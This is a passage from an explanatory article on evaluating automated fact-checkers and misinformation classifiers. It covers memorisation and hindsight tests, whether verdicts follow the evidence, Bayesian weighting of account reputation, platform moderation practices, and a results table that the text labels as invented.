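Masking the names barely affected accuracy because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The model correctly labelled about 240 fewer of the 819 supported claims but about 160 more of the 1,735 refuted ones. Labelling every claim "refuted" would have given an accuracy of 0.679, slightly higher than the model's on the masked claims. The model's rating of the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine changed from almost certainly true to almost certainly false when placeholders replaced "Russia" and "COVID-19".

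Masking might make any claim harder to judge, whether or not the model remembers it, so the test was repeated on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when the names were masked, so masking does not push every model towards "false". A second recent model, phi-4, behaved like Qwen3-14B, with recall falling from 0.277 to 0.039.

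GPT-2-XL is a weak control, though, because its accuracy on the original claims was only 0.606 and it may be too limited to make much use of a name. A better model could use general knowledge about Russia or Kanye West without remembering how the particular story ended. The results are good evidence that Qwen3-14B relied on what it knew about the names, but they don't show how much of that knowledge was memory of the outcome.

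Testing on claims made after a model's training data ends helps, but it does not remove the problem. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims published between October and December 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the four models that disclosed one. Without giving six models any evidence, they asked each to write a fact-checking article about every claim. They then paired the facts in that article one to one with the facts in the human fact-checker's article, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity:

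score = total similarity of the paired facts / number of facts in the human article.

A high score means the model could already supply most of the evidence a human had looked up. By this measure, between 17% and 29% of the claims were at risk. Some concerned long-settled facts, and others could be inferred by combining several older facts. The cutoff for a high score is approximate because the two better versions of the measure agreed with human judgment only 76% and 82% of the time on a sample of 180 claims.

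Claims of this kind raised macro-F1 by up to 11.34 points and changed the ranking of the models. When He and colleagues kept only claims that none of the six could answer from memory, every model scored below 56%, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Newer models may do better, but their scores also need to be separated by whether they could answer the claims from memory. A deployed checker can reasonably use old knowledge, since a recycled hoax deserves the same answer as last time. Relying on it becomes a problem when a developer uses the score to judge how well the system will handle breaking news.

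### Evidence published after the claim

A system that searches can also find the answer in pages published after the claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* measures this by giving Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence for each of 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. In one condition, the researchers kept only pages that they could date to the day of the claim or earlier. The other condition had no date limit.

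| Claims | Number | Accuracy with the date limit | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 |
| Some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 |

The overall gain was 6.3 points before rounding, but much of it came from claims for which the date limit left no evidence. For claims with earlier evidence, later pages added 3.1 points. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because they could not find a trustworthy publication date for about 60% of the evidence, and some of the pages they excluded may have existed before the claim.

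On QuanTemp++, a benchmark of claims about numbers, removing the date limit changed accuracy by only 0.05% (p = 0.87), probably because the evidence was nearly identical in both conditions. 91% of the unrestricted evidence also passed the date limit, and 70% of claims received the same five pieces either way. This result therefore doesn't show that models can resist later evidence. The researchers did not check a sample of their dates by hand, and they used different dating methods for the two benchmarks, so the comparison between them is rough. They also tested evidence dates with only one model.

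### Whether the verdict follows the evidence

A model may receive good evidence without using it. *No Hindsight* trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal representation of each AVeriTeC claim. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.607 with evidence and 0.626 without. Giving it later evidence in training and testing changed its accuracy by only one point. It seemed unaffected by hindsight because it hardly used the evidence. The paper compressed the representation heavily, which may have discarded what the evidence contributed.

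In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt under three conditions: with the claim alone, with the claim and passages from a simple keyword search, and with the claim and the annotators' own evidence.

| Accuracy (%) | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 81.0 | 69.1 |
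| Keyword search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Annotators' evidence | 87.3 | 70.9 |

On AVeriTeC, the model answered correctly on 55 of 63 claims (87.3%) with the annotators' evidence and on 51 with the claim alone, a difference too small to interpret with so few claims. Someone who saw only the 87.3% might conclude that the model had verified the claims, although it scored nearly as high without evidence.

The 38.1% is also ambiguous. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but part of the drop may reflect sound behaviour. A model that receives irrelevant passages and answers "not enough information" has read them correctly, yet the benchmark counts its answer as wrong. A second round of searching raised accuracy on AVeriTeC to 47.6% and lowered it on ClimateCheck to 56.4%.

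ClimateCheck, a dataset of social media claims about the climate, appears to contain wording cues too. Usmanova and colleagues also tested a word-counting model that was given only the claim, and it reached 60.2% accuracy on this dataset. The two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, which both retrieve evidence, scored 37.0% and 39.7%.

A developer can test the use of evidence more directly by changing the evidence while keeping the claim fixed. For example, the developer could take 100 claims and write two sets of passages for each, one supporting the claim and one contradicting it. A model that ignores the passages and always answers "true" or "false" gives each claim the same verdict twice, so it is right in exactly 100 of the 200 cases. A model that follows the evidence should change its verdict, whereas in a metadata swap test the verdict should stay the same. It should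 abstain if the passages are about an unrelated subject. Invented or obscure claims work best, because a model has good reason to distrust a passage that contradicts a well-known fact.

Recently changed facts provide a natural version of this test. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses 225 facts whose values changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tests, so a remembered answer would be out of date. It also records how often a model searches without opening any of the pages it finds. A developer can measure this from the logs of any checker that searches the web.

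Abstentions need checking as well. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence through a checker built on a small open model. They first gave it small collections of the annotators' evidence, and one search returned everything needed for 226 of 228 claims. The checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had decided, although it had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and the program's validation rules overturned its definite verdicts on the other 18.

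One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found the contradicting sentence and correctly reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. The error looks like caution or a failed search if you see only the final answer. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the checker had to search the full source collections, and more elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss.

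Some competitions score the evidence and the verdict together. The AVeriTeC score gives credit for a verdict only if the retrieved evidence matches the annotators' evidence closely enough. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 0.33 and the runner-up 0.27 on 1,000 new claims. Under the previous matching method, the winner would have scored 0.41, behind another system's 0.49. The choice of matching method can therefore change which system ranks first. Entrants also had to use open models and check each claim within a minute, so their scores aren't an upper limit on what systems can achieve.

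### Estimating risk without judging truth

Some tools assess a text without trying to verify its claims. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) aims to estimate the risk that a text is misinformation likely to spread widely. Without information about the text's source, GPT-4o mini scores it on 19 features, including emotional language, a secretive enemy, confusion of correlation with cause, and references that support the text's claims. A logistic regression converts the scores into a risk from 0 to 100, with separate versions for texts of up to 80 words and longer ones. The tool also reports a caution index, which rises when repeated scores differ or the text seems ironic.

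Unlike verification, this approach works when a story first breaks, before evidence exists. It can also show which features raised the score. But it may give a low score to a plainly worded falsehood and a high score to an alarmed but accurate warning. HarbourWatch's sentence would probably get much the same score whether or not the plant had closed.

Spitale and Germani used 764 texts, most of them social media posts that they had labelled true or false themselves, and kept about a fifth for testing. Macro-F1 was 0.788 for short texts and 0.793 for long ones. The share of false texts rose with the risk score:

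| Risk score | Test texts | False (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 35 | 9 |
| 15–34 | 28 | 32 |
| 35–49 | 11 | 36 |
| 50–64 | 18 | 56 |
| 65–79 | 13 | 85 |
| 80 or more | 48 | 88 |

These results show that the score is related to falsehood in this sample. They do not test the tool's stated purpose, because the labels record whether a text was true, not how far it spread. The score is also not fully separate from truth, since one of its 19 features is the language model's direct judgment of whether the text is false or misleading. That feature is among the strongest for long texts. The tool also labels texts that score between 15 and 34 "likely true information", although about a third of the test texts in that range were false.

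About half of the texts in the collection were false, far more than in most feeds. On short texts, the tool flagged 79% of the false ones and 21% of the true ones. At those rates, if only 5% of the posts on a platform were false, about one in six flagged posts would be false. Spitale and Germani propose using the tool to choose posts for human review and advise against basing consequential decisions on its score alone.

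## Deciding when metadata may count, and reporting the result

A platform often has to act on a post before anyone can verify it. HarbourWatch's claim about the water plant appears at 21:14, and the water company may not answer questions until morning. Until then, the platform has the account's record, the first reactions and little else. Whether a classifier should use this metadata depends on what the platform will do with the result.

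### Reputation as evidence

An account that has often posted falsehoods is more likely than others to do so again, so ignoring its record means discarding evidence. The record is easy to look up and available as soon as a post appears. It also helps with claims that are too vague to check or that nobody settles in time. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes posts about the June 2026 mayoral primary in Los Angeles, one of which had 4.6 million views. They falsely claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes had included none for a leading candidate. People and AI programs submitted more than 50 corrections to Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate notes on misleading posts. X showed none of them, because raters with different views did not agree on any.

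Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight a record deserves. In terms of odds, it is

odds of falsehood after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if false) / P(evidence if true).

Suppose 80% of an account's posts are false. The odds that a new post is false are then 4 to 1 before anyone examines its claim. The water company then publishes a notice confirming the closure, which is 20 times as likely to happen if the post is true as if it is false. The odds of falsehood become 4 × 1/20 = 0.2, and the probability is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. For an account whose posts are false 5% of the time, the same notice lowers the probability from 5% to 0.3%. Stronger evidence makes the account's record matter less. If the notice were 1,000 times as likely under a true post, the first account's probability would drop to 0.4%.

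The rule also explains the tie in the earlier example of 1,000 posts. The content model was right 80% of the time, so it was four times as likely to answer "true" for a true post as for a false one. That exactly cancelled the 4 to 1 odds against a post from a disreputable account being true. The evidence from content must be stronger than 4 to 1 to make such a post more likely true than false.

The starting figure is often uncertain. HarbourWatch has three false ratings and no true ones. Adding one imaginary false post and one imaginary true one gives a simple estimate of its rate of falsehood, (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%. But if only a tenth of posts on the platform are false, one imaginary false post and nine true ones make a better starting point, and the estimate drops to 4/13, or 31%. Fact-checkers also tend to pick doubtful posts, so even a long record may overstate how often an account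 is wrong. A developer can test the estimates on randomly chosen posts. Of those with an estimate near 80%, about 80% should be false.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the two signals are independent given the truth of the post. Among true posts, a given content score must be equally likely whoever the poster is, and likewise among false posts. A content score can easily break this condition. Suppose the content model recognises HarbourWatch's style and gives odds of 4 to 1 for falsehood only because the account's earlier posts were false. Multiplying by the account's own odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or a 94% probability that the post is false. But both odds come from the same track record, which supports only 80%.

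To check for double counting, the developer can measure how often the content model flags true posts and false posts, separately for reputable and disreputable accounts. If the rates differ between the two kinds of account, the developer has to estimate the strength of the evidence separately for each.

### Where metadata fails

A new account has no history, so the platform can only assign it the average for new accounts. If that average is poor, a resident who joins to report a locked gate is at a disadvantage.

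Engagement data exists only after people have seen an article. *Fake News Early Detection* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2019) divides an article's life into three stages, in which someone writes it, an outlet publishes it, and users spread it. Engagement appears only in the third. The paper also cites psychological research that people trust a story more after repeated exposure and are hard to correct afterwards. To give a sense of the scale, videos that TikTok removed under its misinformation policy received about 459 million views from users in the EU, according to the company's *Report March 2026* (2026). Engagement can also be manipulated, as Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

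Relying on metadata also penalizes true posts from distrusted accounts. If a platform limited every post from the disreputable accounts in the 1,000-post example, it would restrict 400 false posts and 100 true ones. Mistakenly restricting those true posts may do the most harm, since few other people may be reporting the same thing. The restrictions may also affect some political groups more than others, which is the concern behind the Rutgers fairness study.

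Past labels can reinforce themselves. Suppose two accounts each post falsehoods 10% of the time, but one happened to have a post rated false early on. The platform therefore checks 90 of that account's posts and only 10 of the other's, and finds nine false posts from the first and one from the second. The first account now has nine times as many false ratings, so if the platform judges accounts by that count, it will check the first even more. Dividing by the number of posts checked corrects this, giving 10% for both, provided that the platform picked the posts at random. If it picked each account's most suspicious posts, even the corrected rates will be too high. A platform can limit the problem by always checking some posts at random, whatever their metadata, and estimating accounts' rates from those.

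### Matching the metadata to the decision

The same 80% estimate may justify one action and not another, because mistakes differ in cost. Let p be the probability that a post is false, and let c be the harm of acting on a true post, measured against the benefit of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

p > c / (1 + c).

**Choosing what to check first.** A needless check takes only a reviewer's time. If c is 0.05, a check is worthwhile for any post with more than about a 5% chance of being false. Reviewers can't check all of those, so a reasonable start is to rank them by the probability of falsehood multiplied by the expected number of further views. A HarbourWatch post with an 80% chance of being false and 2,000 expected views scores 1,600. A newspaper's post with a 5% chance and 500,000 expected views scores 25,000, so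 it should come first. The calculation uses engagement to estimate how much harm a false post could do, not whether the post is false.

Users on X already request checks in a similar way. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) analyses 1.1 million notes and requests for notes from June 2024 to May 2025. Requests were concentrated on posts with many views and influential authors, while the notes people wrote covered a broader range. Showing requests to the most experienced writers made them respond faster. *Request a Note*, a study of 98,685 posts with requests, found that contributors favoured posts that were more misleading and authors with greater exposure to misinformation. Only 12% of the posts received a note that a top contributor wrote in response to a request.

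**Limiting reach.** Suppressing a true post harms its author and readers. If that harm equals the benefit of limiting a false post, the threshold for limiting a post is a 50% probability that it is false. If the harm is four times as large, the threshold is 80%. HarbourWatch's post is at that threshold under one estimate of the account's record and far below it under the other. Account history can support a short, reversible limit if the history comes from ratings of individual posts and the new claim could cause serious harm. Likes and shares are weaker grounds, since a true warning can spread as fast as a hoax.

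A platform should not base a verdict of "false" on the poster's record, even if the record makes that verdict more probable, because the verdict concerns the claim, which other accounts may repeat. Meta, for example, attaches fact-checkers' ratings to identical and nearly identical posts. If a rating rested on HarbourWatch's record, the platform would also mark the city newspaper's copy of the sentence as false. The verdict would then enter HarbourWatch's record and count as new evidence against its next post.

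There is one exception. If an account calling itself the water company announces the closure, the account's identity is part of the claim, so checking it is part of verifying the post.

| Decision | Metadata that can justify it | What else the platform needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check this post first | Account history, expected reach, user reports | Some checks chosen at random |
| Limit reach for a while | Account history based on item-level ratings | A potentially harmful claim, an end date, prompt review and an appeal |
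| Publish a verdict of "false" | None, unless the claim concerns the account itself | Evidence against the claim |

### What platforms say they use

The major platforms describe all three decisions, though in different terms. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, which covers countries outside the United States, describes a program that uses people's responses to posts, including reports of false information and comments expressing disbelief, to predict which posts are likely to be misinformation. Meta may show these posts lower in the feed until somebody reviews them. Independent fact-checkers then rate the content, and their work can include calling sources and authenticating images.

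Metadata therefore helps choose posts for review and can temporarily limit their reach, while people give the verdict. The comments calling HarbourWatch's post a hoax could still reduce its audience during the hours when a true warning would be most useful. Meta's description doesn't include the weight of each signal or the rate of wrong predictions, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

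Meta has long known these signals are unreliable. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) explains that user reports alone did not trigger a fact-check, because some people report posts when they dislike the poster. A product manager said, "There are no clean signals about false news." Facebook's *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (2019) added another signal, whether the page sharing a post had spread misinformation before.

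Account history can also matter after a verdict. According to *Our approach to misinformation*, Meta may reduce the distribution of all posts from accounts that repeatedly share content rated false. This may deter repeat sharing, but it also reduces the reach of their accurate posts.

In the United States, Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers with a system like X's. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says that the order in which contributors see notes to rate depends partly on how recent and viral the post is. A note appears only if enough people who usually disagree about notes find it helpful. That decision uses the raters' past ratings but not the poster's record. Meta also hides the names of note writers so that raters judge the note by its content. A published note doesn't limit the post's reach.

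X likewise requires agreement between contributors with different points of view, and publishes its algorithm and data. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X has let AI accounts write notes since late 2025, but that human raters still decide which ones appear. Agreement does not amount to verification, however. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, points out that the system rests on the assumptions that raters are diverse, independent and acting in good faith, and that their consensus approximates accuracy.

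TikTok limits a video's reach according to the type of claim it contains. It keeps unverified claims about emergencies and potentially very harmful claims that fact-checkers are still reviewing out of its For You feed, the main stream of recommended videos. A video with HarbourWatch's claim would probably be kept out too, whoever posted it. In the period covered by its March 2026 report, TikTok made about 298,000 videos from the EU ineligible for the feed under its misinformation policy and removed about 218,000. Machine learning does much of the detection, and moderators with access to fact-checkers help confirm violations.

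YouTube relies more openly on publishers. For news, politics, medicine and science, it ranks authoritative sources higher in search results and recommendations, using signals that include relevance and freshness. This is a judgment about which source to show first, so YouTube can rank a video lower without telling viewers that it is false.

### What researchers build instead

Many academic classifiers output a verdict directly, which Xiao and Mayer's review shows is a poor fit for what platforms need. The review covers 248 papers from 2009 to 2024. Most came from highly cited surveys and Google Scholar searches, and 29 came from a separate search of security conferences. Xiao and Mayer recorded the target and evaluation of every paper, and examined the data, models and features of 87 in depth.

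Many of the papers cite slow manual fact-checking as their motivation, but fewer than 5% tested a method in real time, and those that did reported steep drops in performance. Fewer than 10% used data from the time of the study. Other methods needed labelled examples about a breaking story, which a platform doesn't have when the story breaks. Many of the papers on detecting suspicious accounts trained classifiers on lists that investigators had compiled by hand, sometimes with information that was never public. Such a classifier can find accounts that resemble those on the list, but not new kinds of behaviour.

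Xiao and Mayer also tried to repeat three studies, and obtained both code and data in fewer than 30% of their attempts.

- **News articles.** A neural network reached 99.5% accuracy on ISOT, the newswire corpus that Verma audited. Xiao and Mayer then took 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times* and changed names, figures or verbs in half of each set, so that those articles became false but kept their style. Accuracy was 51% on the Reuters set and 49% on the other, no better than guessing.
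- **Reddit accounts.** A system for finding troll accounts used six counts of interactions with known trolls. Only one of them, comments on posts where trolls had also commented, consistently gave more than 60% accuracy. Most of the others did no better than chance. The data had no timestamps, so the system could not examine whether accounts acted together.
- **News websites.** A classifier rated 1,066 sites from their articles, Wikipedia pages, web addresses, traffic and social media accounts. On 11 of 12 test sets, the text features alone performed about as well as the full set. The other metadata therefore added little, although the text may still have revealed the publisher.

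The article test is the reverse of a metadata swap. It changed the facts and kept the style, so a model that verified claims should have changed its classification. The paper's separate error rates are hard to reconcile, because the network classified 73% of the original Reuters articles as true but supposedly classified every unedited article in the half-edited set as false. The overall accuracy is more useful, and it agrees with Verma's finding that models can classify this corpus by its style.

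The review is a limited guide to current systems because it covers only English text, favours highly cited papers, and leaves extensive treatment of large language models to later work. One reader coded most of the papers, though two readers agreed strongly on the 30 they both checked. Even so, there is a clear mismatch between the papers and what platforms need. Xiao and Mayer recommend more research on hybrid systems, in which a program quickly brings urgent cases to human moderators. *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* (2025) reaches a similar view from philosophy, arguing that misinformation models are at most a kind of recommender system and cannot literally detect truth.

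### A results table that shows the share of metadata

To report how much a classifier depends on metadata, a developer can train three versions, using content alone, metadata alone and both, and test each under every split. The numbers below are invented. Each test set has 1,000 posts, of which half are true and 150 are off-pattern. "Unseen accounts" are missing from the training data but may have a record on the platform. For the flip rate, the developer scored each post once under a reputable account and once under a disreputable one.

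| Split (invented results) | Inputs | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on off-pattern posts (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Content only | 80 | 74 | 0 |
| Random | Metadata only | 88 | 30 | 89 |
| Random | Both | 91 | 46 | 48 |
| Unseen accounts | Content only | 76 | 70 | 0 |
| Unseen accounts | Metadata only | 78 | 8 | 83 |
| Unseen accounts | Both | 82 | 34 | 51 |
| Unseen accounts, later dates | Content only | 71 | 66 | 0 |
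| Unseen accounts, later dates | Metadata only | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Unseen accounts, later dates | Both | 75 | 32 | 47 |

A paper that reported only the best result would give 91%. On accounts and dates outside the training data, the same design reaches 75%, four points more than content alone. Adding metadata gains 91 correct answers among the 850 posts that fit their account's reputation and loses 51 among the 150 that don't, a net gain of 40. With metadata, the model more often misses false posts from respected accounts and more often flags accurate posts from distrusted ones.

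The table doesn't support a single percentage for metadata's share of the result. In the last split, guessing would score 50%, so the combined model gains 25 points. Adding metadata to a content-only model gains four points, and adding content to a metadata-only model gains five. Either input could supply the remaining 16. Metadata's contribution is therefore anywhere from four to 20 points, depending on which input the developer counts first. The flip rate shows how the trained model uses this overlap. Swapping the account reverses 47% of its verdicts.

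The content-only model has a flip rate of zero only because it receives no metadata, so it must still pass the tests of evidence use before anyone can call its 71% score verification.

The combined model might be worth using for a review queue, provided that reviewers also check some posts at random. Neither model is fit to issue verdicts, since the combined model gets about two-thirds of off-pattern posts wrong and the content-only model gets 29% of its answers wrong.

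The developer should also report margins of error for real results. With 1,000 independent posts, overall accuracy has a margin of about three percentage points, while accuracy on the 150 off-pattern posts has a margin of up to eight. The developer should report macro-F1 as well, unless the classes are the same size and the errors are spread evenly between them, as assumed here. On a platform where false posts are rarer than in the test set, a larger share of the posts the model flags as false will actually be true.

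Several facts belong beside the table because the numbers mean little without them:

- what the raters labelled, and how often a random check agreed with the labels
- every metadata field the model received, and the prediction time
- how many accounts, publishers and events each test set contains
- how the developer defined a reputable account and chose the accounts for the swap test

The written claim can then match the evidence. For the invented model, it could read: "On later posts from unseen accounts, the classifier agreed with item-level labels 75% of the time, compared with 71% from content alone. It was right on 32% of posts that went against their account's reputation. We recommend it for choosing posts to review."
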